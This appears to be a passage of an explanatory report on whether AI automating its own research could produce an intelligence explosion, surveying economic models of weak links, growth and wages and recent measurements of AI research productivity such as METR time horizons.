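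Chan and colleagues name several biases in the estimates. Ho and Whitfill's data come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, and some of the gains they credit to software may have depended on that growth, in which case their estimate of the return would be too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Using the number of authors on published papers to measure research effort could bias the result either way.

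### More researchers or better ones

Simply counting researchers also assumes that quantity can substitute for quality. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this assumption has the implausible implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

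Tadepalli instead treats research as a large set of tasks that must all get done. In his model, "capability" is the share of these tasks that AI can perform, and "efficiency" is how much work AI does on them with a given amount of computing power. Software can cause an explosion only if both improve fast enough, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other.

If only efficiency improves, people become the weak link. Let α be the share of tasks AI can do, and σ (sigma) a measure of how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. However cheap AI becomes, research output cannot exceed

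(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the human staff could produce alone. With Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, automating half the tasks raises output at most sixfold, and automating 90% raises it at most about 370-fold. If tasks cannot replace one another at all, the limits are twofold and tenfold.

If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, the company spreads the same computing power over more tasks and gains no AI workers. Better efficiency lets the same computing power run more AI workers, just as population growth increases the number of human researchers.

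Tadepalli estimates an AI model's capability using its "time horizon", a measure published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. This estimate assumes that METR's 96 test tasks have roughly the same mix of lengths as real AI research, which nobody has been able to check.

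Tadepalli's central estimate of the return is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and each has to exceed 1. He then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The inputs are too uncertain, and his model leaves out full automation and the chips companies need for experiments. It also counts better-than-human judgement about what to research only as a gain in efficiency.

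He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely constraint, since it had the lower return in 80% of the draws. But researchers know least about how fast efficiency improves. One of his sources, which uses the falling price of running AI models, implies a 3.2-fold improvement each year, while another implies only about 9%. The return to efficiency would be about 1.4 using the first figure alone and about 0.1 using the second.

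### Shortages of chips, data and time

The 9% figure comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues. They retrained older kinds of AI model with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest models. Tadepalli reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more as computing power grows contributed a factor of about 2,700, and the rest, a factor of only about 2.6, does not depend on scale.

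Companies might therefore discover better algorithms but need more chips to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic quality, A. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing unless T grows too. But the problem may be smaller than past experience suggests. Computing power was growing quickly, so researchers had good reason to look for algorithms that worked well at large scales. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for other kinds.

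Research also uses chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than for the final training of its models. Millions of automated researchers would be much less useful if they had to wait for chips to test their ideas.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for scarce experimental computing, using changes in the relative price of the two, but their findings were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues conclude from the same work that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove this constraint by themselves, because companies would make their largest runs correspondingly more ambitious. The constraint is much weaker if researchers can learn enough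 about large models from small experiments. They already extrapolate from very small models with some success, so how far this works may be the most useful question for AI companies to test.

Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models already get around this shortage by making many attempts and learning from those that succeed. The same method suits AI research, since a program can often measure whether a change helped. It suits biology less, because finding out whether an attempt worked may require a slow and costly laboratory experiment.

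Training also takes time. The longest runs last three months or more. If software progressed ten times faster than it does today, its quality would double about every two weeks. Most gains would then have to come from improving existing models or from making training much shorter. Chan and colleagues say that both are possible but that nobody knows how far either can go.

### Narrow gains and temporary spurts

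Even a loop that met the condition might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities, such as software and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check the answer. AI could become better than people at improving algorithms but still lack the data to improve at messier work.

A system that is good only at optimising AI might still discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples or keep learning while in use, and those advances would help in many other fields.

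Progress might also speed up for a while and then slow down. Suppose training a model has two parts that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that part's computing to a tenth reduces the total from 100 units to 55. Eliminating it reduces the total only to 50, so improvements to that part can at most halve the total. Some methods of improvement also have low limits. If software uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, improving the software can at most double its performance on that chip.

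Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are likely because AI will help with some parts of model development more than others. A few months of rapid gains would therefore be weak evidence of lasting acceleration, especially if the gains all came from tasks that are easy to check.

### When chips and money join the loop

An acceleration is easier if chips can also improve and increase in number. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. This creates a technological feedback loop. For example, better AI software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. There is also an economic feedback loop, in which automation raises output and the extra output pays for more chips and research. In the model, growth becomes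 "explosive", meaning faster than exponential, if the two loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues about the model, reports that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough to cause explosive growth, and that automating 8% would double long-run growth. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because chip research has had much weaker diminishing returns than other sectors.

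In their best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. Within six years, the model reaches a singularity, the point at which output becomes infinite.

That result depends on how the model combines tasks. Davidson and colleagues use a standard formula called Cobb–Douglas, in which the tasks that only people can do never cap output. If AI does tasks that carry 5% of the weight in production, each thousandfold increase in AI work raises output by 41%. With weak links, the gains run out, and in the formula Tadepalli uses for research, with σ at 0.61, even unlimited AI work on 5% of tasks could raise output by only about 14%.

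The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti object that as AI work becomes abundant, more of it adds less and less, and growth slows. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter, but reply that AI may keep taking over new tasks, and that growth can still become explosive if this happens fast enough. Their reply is mathematically sound, but it depends on how quickly the remaining tasks can be automated, and there are no good data on that, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

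The six-year figure is best treated as an illustration of how strong the loops could be if nothing held them up. Davidson and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation that leaves out bottlenecks, and say that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity. Local opposition can also block the data centres that house the chips. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

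### The shape of an explosion

Many models of AI progress use the equation dA/dt = kA^r, in which A is capability. If r is greater than 1, capability becomes infinite at a finite date, as output did in the earlier worked example. Ord avoids this by making the rate of improvement proportional to A log(A), which still makes capability grow faster than exponentially.

A more important omission is the time each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Rewriting the software that manages a model's work could take seconds, training a new model could take months, and inventing a new way to make chips could take decades. The usual equation treats the feedback as continuous, as if each improvement instantly began producing the next.

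If AI improves in separate rounds, its capability can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many rounds finish before then. This can happen if each round takes half as long as the one before. But rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on would take infinitely long in total, even though they become arbitrarily short. And if every round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit in a year, so capability would still be finite after a year even if each round multiplied it enormously.

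Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink all the way to zero. He considers the following sequence plausible:

1. People do the research, and capability grows at a steady percentage rate.
2. AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter, and the growth rate rises.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length, and growth settles at a new, much faster percentage rate.
4. Capability approaches a limit, and growth slows.

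That limit could be well short of perfect intelligence. Current chip technology, the design of neural networks or a lack of training data might each stop the process earlier.

This makes an explosion hard to identify while it is happening. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would never make capability infinite if the pattern continued, although it would look alarming. A measurement over a limited period also can't establish what happens later, because the loop may strengthen or weaken. Ord would therefore treat a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and would also look at how quickly generation times are falling.

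The choice of scale can also mislead. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating system, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. METR's time horizon has a different weakness. It could in principle become infinite if a system did every kind of task in the test with perfect reliability, even though that system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

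### How likely, and how soon?

Chan and colleagues give no probability for an intelligence explosion. They expect AI to do much more of AI research over the next few years and say that full automation in that time deserves to be taken seriously. METR's time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. In what they call a tentative extrapolation, Chan and colleagues calculate that if this continues, by the middle of 2028 AI will complete research projects that take people several months.

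Their case for an explosion is that automated researchers would be extremely numerous and keep improving. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's, while leading AI companies employ thousands. They also consider obstacles, including diminishing returns, shortages of chips and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that inherently take time. They conclude that the available evidence is consistent with an explosion despite these obstacles, which is weaker than saying one is likely.

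Chan and colleagues also say that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it. They base this on Cunningham and colleagues' work, so the two papers are not independent evidence for it.

Forecasts vary partly because people are forecasting different events. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Clark's estimate is compatible with either of the other two, since a system might build its successor without making progress much faster.

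In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that ideas get harder to find, slow steps hold up fast ones, and physical resources are limited. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance. He thinks a claim this extraordinary needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered.

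Part of this dispute now depends on estimates of the return to research. These estimates already allow for ideas getting harder to find, and several are still above 1. The chess example also weakens the argument from linear gains, because it shows that the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. But the estimates cover only a few years, and a rise to many times human intelligence would require the return to stay above 1 through improvements far larger than anyone has observed. Thorstad's doubts that the return would stay that high are still reasonable.

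They apply much less to a limited acceleration, such as Ord's example of AI research that runs at a constant ten times the human pace.

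## How much would faster research change the wider economy?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, even in a conservative scenario where AI research never becomes self-sustaining and power shortages have stopped companies from scaling up training runs. A century of 2% growth multiplies output 7.2-fold, and fitting that into ten years takes growth of about 22% a year. But output would grow that fast only if the economy could put the new technology to use quickly, which many economists who study automation doubt.

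### A century in a decade

The argument starts from parity, the point at which AI systems together can do almost all the thinking that human researchers do. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably reach parity within two decades and might reach it within one. If AI at first adds the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers to the roughly ten million people who do research, and AI research effort keeps growing 25-fold a year, it will overtake human effort in about 17 months. At fivefold a year, this would take just under three years.

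They conservatively assume that AI research effort grows fivefold a year in the decade after parity, with algorithms improving 2.5-fold and the computing power that runs the models doubling each year. Over ten years, that multiplies research effort about ten million-fold. In their aggressive scenario, 25-fold yearly growth continues for the whole decade, multiplying research effort about a hundred trillion-fold.

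After allowing for diminishing returns to research, they calculate that making a century's progress in a decade would require research effort to almost double every year, reaching about 600 times its starting level. Research effort grows far more than this in the conservative scenario, which they estimate would deliver more than 300 years' worth of progress.

The requirement depends heavily on λ, which measures how well researchers can work in parallel. The table below applies the Jones model, with λ/β set to one third and technology initially improving by 2% a year.

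| λ | Rise in research effort needed for a century in a decade | Progress in a decade if effort rises ten million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,500-fold | 216 years |
| 0.5 | 140,000-fold | 160 years |
| 0.1 | 3 × 10^17-fold | 23 years |

The first two rows require much more than a 600-fold increase, but the conservative scenario still easily exceeds the requirement. It falls short in the last row, where even a hundred trillion-fold increase would bring only about 62 years of progress. That row corresponds to Trammell's suggestion that extra researchers working on the same product soon stop helping.

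To allow for the laboratories and instruments that research also needs, MacAskill and Moorhouse round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten. Their conservative scenario still exceeds the result a thousandfold. (Their text at one point gives the increase in this scenario as ten billion-fold, but their own table gives ten million-fold, which matches fivefold growth for ten years.)

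The factor of ten is the weakest step. It relies on the assumption that enough thinking can make up for missing experiments, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to believe this. AI researchers could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments. People could move from desk research into laboratories, and robots could take over later. These are good reasons to expect more from each experiment, but they do not establish that a factor of ten is enough.

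### Fast fields and slow fields

Progress would be quickest where researchers can check an idea by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics, computer science and computational biology. It would be slower in particle physics or drug development, where experiments are expensive or slow. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, has predicted more than 200 million protein structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that doing this by experiment would, in some ways, have taken millions of researcher-years. A predicted structure can help a chemist choose a drug candidate, but researchers still have to test the drug in patients.

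MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that total progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest field. Even with no advance in medicine or particle physics, enough progress in other fields could add up to a century's worth overall. This is a reasonable way to count discoveries but not to estimate economic output, because three centuries of progress in mathematics would do little for an economy short of houses, nurses and electricity.

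### Factories that build factories

For output to keep pace with faster research, machines would also have to take over physical work. Capable enough robots could mine materials, make parts, assemble more robots and build new factories, power stations and chip plants. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the resulting growth an "industrial explosion".

They expect it to start gradually, because people would have to help build the first robots. Early demand would be for humanoid robots, since most equipment suits human hands. Specialised robots would follow as factories adapted to them. In the meantime, AI could direct human workers.

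The two main obstacles to wider use of robots are control and cost. Better AI directly improves control. On cost, mass-produced goods tend to get cheaper by a similar percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, which is a fall of about 27% per doubling. Robot prices might fall in a similar way.

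MacAskill and Moorhouse infer from how fast manufacturers now build factories and robots that industrial output could double every few years or even every few months. They add that growth could eventually peak at an even faster rate, since living things copy themselves in days or weeks. But an economy that doubles in months has to double its mines, power lines and ports just as quickly. If a robot factory can copy itself in six months but an electricity connection takes three years, the new factory will stand idle until it is connected.

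### The weak-link argument

Growth economists use the same idea to explain why spectacular technologies have had modest effects. Michael Kremer called his version the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that people today have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people had in the 1970s, but because someone still has to decide what to calculate, they are not 100 million times more productive.

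How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, σ is the percentage by which its relative use rises. When σ is below 1, use rises by less than the price falls, so the economy spends a shrinking share of its income on the tasks that become cheaper. The fastest-improving tasks then matter less and less to total output.

With σ at 0.5, the arithmetic is the same as for a job whose tasks are done one after another. Suppose ten equally long tasks take people ten hours. If machines do five of them instantly, the job takes five hours and output doubles. If machines do nine, the job takes one hour and output rises tenfold. Output can't rise further until machines take over the last task.

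That calculation assumes that the people whose tasks disappeared don't help with the remaining ones. If they do help, and do those tasks equally well, the remaining work takes two and a half hours instead of five, and output rises fourfold.

| Share of tasks that become instant | Rise in output if workers stay put | Growth per year over a decade | Rise in output if displaced workers help with the rest | Growth per year over a decade |
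|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5-fold | 4% | 2.25-fold | 8% |
| Half | 2-fold | 7% | 4-fold | 15% |
| 90% | 10-fold | 26% | 100-fold | 58% |

A century of 2% growth raises output 7.2-fold. To achieve the same rise, machines would have to take over more than 86% of tasks if displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks, or 63% if they do. If tasks are harder to substitute for one another (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.3), those shares rise to 99% and 75%. The pace of the increase matters as much as the share of tasks automated. If output rises tenfold over thirty years instead of ten, it grows by only 8% a year.

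Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general formula for the case in which other inputs stay put. If a group of tasks accounts for a share s of all costs and machines become infinitely productive at them, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The share is measured by cost, not by the number of tasks. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer.

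They also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they assume earns half of labour's two-thirds share of income, or a third of the total. With σ at 0.3, making that third of the economy infinitely productive raises output by only about 19%. The result is very sensitive to σ. Output rises by 50% if σ is 0.5 and more than triples if σ is 0.75. The calculation also leaves out what displaced office workers could add by retraining for physical jobs. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as a whole, so σ is probably below 1. However, that estimate does not show how easily some tasks could replace others once AI could reorganise the way people do them.

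The formula poses a serious problem for the idea of a century's progress in a decade when it is applied to research. If thinking makes up half of research costs and σ is 0.5, unlimited thinking would only double effective research effort, far short of a 600-fold increase. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites work by the economist Benjamin Jones in which hard-to-improve research steps limit what AI can contribute. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument therefore requires either that thinking can replace experiments much more easily than a σ of 0.5 allows, or that robots expand experimental work as well.

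Weak links slow the economic gains from AI, but they do not slow harm in the same way. Jones points out that breaking one link can do great damage, for instance if someone uses a powerful AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The harm might therefore come well before most of the gains.

### What the models project

Jones and Tonetti also build a model in which automation spreads over time, in research as well as production, and fit it to American history since 1950.

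By one estimate, the productivity of machines at a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people in private business. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) would have grown 87% less by 2023. Growth came mostly from giving machines more tasks, rather than from using better machines for the same ones.

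The weakest part of this history is the record of what firms automated and when. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation was actually half as fast, the estimated gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. They also describe the draft as preliminary.

They project two futures:

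- **AI continues the past.** The productivity of machines keeps growing 3.6 points a year faster than that of people. Growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its present trend.
- **AI breaks with the past.** All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

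In slides presented in May 2026, Jones raised the second projection to 13% growth by 2040. The dates are illustrative, since the March version of this scenario starts in 2020 with growth at 4.2%, about twice the actual trend. Growth can also become rapid in the first scenario. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth eventually settles at 19% a year, though this takes more than a century.

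Whether machines take over the last few tasks has little effect on the economy in the near term. Jones and Tonetti compare cases in which people always keep 3% of tasks, in which their share shrinks towards zero, and in which machines take over every task. In the scenario that continues past trends, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. After that, growth falls to about 0.5% a year in the first case and explodes in the third.

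Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a working paper from May 2024, gives an even lower estimate. Jones and Tonetti report that he expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or under 1% in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, or about 7% in total.

One objection to such low estimates is that they count the savings from doing today's tasks more cheaply but leave out new science and full automation. This is a good objection to calculations like the one for free software, because nobody can use today's spending to estimate the gains from a cure for a disease or a robot that can rewire a house. It is a weaker objection to Jones and Tonetti's fuller model, which includes automated research and a case in which machines do everything. However, that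 model has a fixed set of tasks, so new inventions can provide better ways to till soil or keep accounts, but not entirely new kinds of work.

The more important disagreement is over how soon automation spreads. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because automation would come earlier than Jones assumes. History can't settle this, because the private-business scenario assumes that AI resembles earlier machines, which is the point in dispute. But nobody has shown that machines in nursing or construction can improve as fast as computers did.

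Experts disagree about these economic effects mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how fast AI will progress, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). One speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* expects economists to find a forecast of 10% growth by 2035 insanely high and AI researchers to find it insanely low.

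### What would delay growth, and what would cap it

Some obstacles delay economic gains without reducing them, and these delays can keep growth low for decades. Others limit how high output can go, but that limit matters only once output gets near it.

The need for **physical experiments** mostly delays faster research. While the number of laboratories grows slowly, extra thinking brings diminishing gains, and the pace of research can level off. But an economy can build more laboratories, and once robots can build and run them, the number of experiments can grow along with the rest of industry.

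Clinical trials are harder to speed up because part of the delay is the time treatments take to show their effects in patients. If a treatment takes five years to show its effect, testing a thousand treatments at once still takes five years. If each generation of treatments depends on the results of the last, only two generations can be tested in a decade. Better simulation could reduce failures without shortening the wait. Growth figures would understate the harm from this delay, since Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that better health could matter more to people than AI's effect on total output.

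**Energy** first delays growth, while power stations and grids are built, and limits it only much later. That limit is high. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts would provide a hundred times today's energy supply, enough for more than six doublings of output if energy use rose in step with it. Even with plentiful fuel, waste heat limits energy use. Fusion plants producing half as much power as the Earth receives from the sun would warm the planet by tens of degrees.

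**Land** is the clearest limit on output, because no factory can make more of it. If land and other fixed resources earn 5% of income and everything else becomes unlimited, then by the formula above output can rise at most 20-fold if σ is 0.5, but only 3.6-fold if σ is 0.3. Spread over a decade, those increases would average 35% and 14% growth a year. Taller buildings and better crops can raise the limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse are less concerned about minerals, and say that industry has used only a tiny fraction of the accessible iron, copper and silicon.

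**Regulation** can delay growth or limit it. The American regulator held its key meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this was partly because it had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. That kind of rule causes a delay of weeks, whereas a law that reserves a task for people creates a weak link that better technology cannot remove. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a model of rapid AI adoption, lists legally required human involvement as one reason automation might never reach every task. Legislators can change such laws, however, and the pressure to do so would grow with the amount of output the laws held back.

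**Slow adoption** only delays the effect of faster research, but it may be the longest delay. Thomas Edison began experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s, but Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee that draws on the economic historian Paul David, dates the end of the move to electric factories to the 1940s. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held a race for them in 2005. Firms also have to check an AI system's work, settle who is liable for its mistakes and connect it to everything else they use. A speaker in the Epoch AI podcast disagrees, saying that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected obstacles have not appeared. Software can reach millions of users in a day, but factories still need time to replace their equipment.

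### Wages and labour's share of income

Workers benefit from supplying the weak links. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Jones observes that there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, so faster reading makes the rest of their work more valuable. Jones argues that automating even 75% of an occupation's tasks can raise its wages.

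If AI could instantly do three-quarters of a radiologist's work, each radiologist could handle four times as many patients. If hospitals then had only twice as many patients to scan, they would need half as many radiologists. Pay and employment hold up when cheaper scans bring in enough new demand.

Jones contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers, for whom driving is nearly the whole job. Once a machine can do all of a job, employers have no reason to pay a person more than the machine costs for the same work. Suppose the computing that replaces an office worker costs $15,000, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, and interest and wear add up to a third of this each year. The machine then costs $5,000 a year plus electricity, and a person doing identical work could not expect to earn much more. To earn more, people would have to find tasks at which machines were worse or more expensive.

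Automation has two opposing effects on the share of total income that goes to workers. When machines take over more tasks, the income from those tasks goes to the machines' owners. When machines get better at tasks they already do, those tasks become cheaper, and spending shifts towards the scarce work that people still do. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the first effect is larger when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so capital's share rises.

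In the model by Jones and Tonetti, the outcome depends on whether automation is ever complete:

| What machines eventually do | Capital's share of income | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Rises to 100% | Explosive |
| A share that approaches 100% without reaching it | Settles at about 36% | Depends on how fast machines improve |
| 97% of tasks, with people keeping 3% | Falls to zero | About 0.5% a year |

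If people always keep 3% of tasks, as in the last row, machines become so plentiful that their services cost almost nothing. Nearly all income then goes to wages for the people doing those tasks, even though the other 97% are automated.

Wages can rise even when labour's share of income falls. If output rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while labour's share drops from 60% to 10%, total wages rise by two-thirds, from 60 to 100. The owners of capital gain far more. Under full automation, growth no longer protects wages, because production does not need workers and cheaper machines pull wages down.

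Most income would then go to the owners of machines and land. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such ownership is already much more concentrated than income, and that people without it would find it increasingly hard to catch up by working. Jones stresses that such an economy would be extremely rich, so governments could afford generous redistribution, and that rich countries already redistribute a great deal. But he notes that labour is the main thing many people have to sell. If its value collapsed before new taxes or wider ownership were in place, these people could become poorer while total output grew rapidly.

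## What do measurements show so far?

The forecasts of faster growth all assume that AI can speed up research. The most direct measurements of whether it already does come from AI companies. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence is patchier elsewhere in science, and researchers studying the wider economy have mostly found gains on particular tasks rather than faster growth.

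### Task horizons

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI progress. METR times people on a large set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 about 4 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, about 3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, but with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. It had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had too few failures to establish an upper limit. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real.

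On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, states that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also states that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold rise each year. METR's original estimate, according to *METR Time Horizons*, was a doubling every seven months, or a 3.3-fold rise each year. The human times for the longest new tasks are estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than the earlier ones.

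The new tests also included work that calls for judgement, which the models did badly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is hard to train models on successful attempts when nobody can quickly tell which attempts succeeded. The result on designing evaluations matters more than the one on philosophy because designing good tests is part of AI research.

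In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. This affects the level of the horizon more than its trend. If METR's testers were consistently twice as slow as typical experts, correcting for this would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time the same. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that METR's original tasks had answers a computer could score, involved no other agents, and rarely included penalties for mistakes or limits on resources. If models improve faster on tidy tasks like these than on messy ones, the trend will overstate their progress on messy tasks.

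### The same measure on real research

OpenAI has published figures that help to test this. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, an update from November 2026, the company estimates how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own:

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

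Drawing a curve like METR's through each pair of figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon on real work therefore doubled roughly every five months, nearly as fast as METR's, but in October it was still only about an eighteenth of a 40-hour week.

If the agent has to succeed 80% of the time, the horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. A curve based on two points is uncertain, especially at 80%, which lies well outside them, but Naam reaches a similar result in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools, and at about 9 minutes at Google. Projections from benchmark scores are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. He also finds that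 OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those projections imply.

Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer would take, while an expert in the particular field might need only a tenth as long. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave a roughly threefold gap at OpenAI. The slow growth at 80% is harder to explain.

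Which threshold matters depends on how hard the work is to check. An agent that fails half the time is still useful if a researcher can spot the failure in a minute and try again, but much less useful if the failure is hidden. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Success also varies with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so if they hand over harder work as agents improve, the success rate will understate the improvement.

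### Code counts and staff surveys

Anthropic's best-known figures measure activity rather than progress. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code the company approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, though a person may still have decided what the code should do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited the company's figures, which it published days after filing to go public.

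A more ambitious measure is the share of research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that it completes the work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report a rise from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. The share of work that Claude leads is also not necessarily its share of research progress. In METR's later interviews at Anthropic, staff said that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

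In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern" that could, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the claim is best read as meaning that the system can do such work, without implying that it does so reliably.

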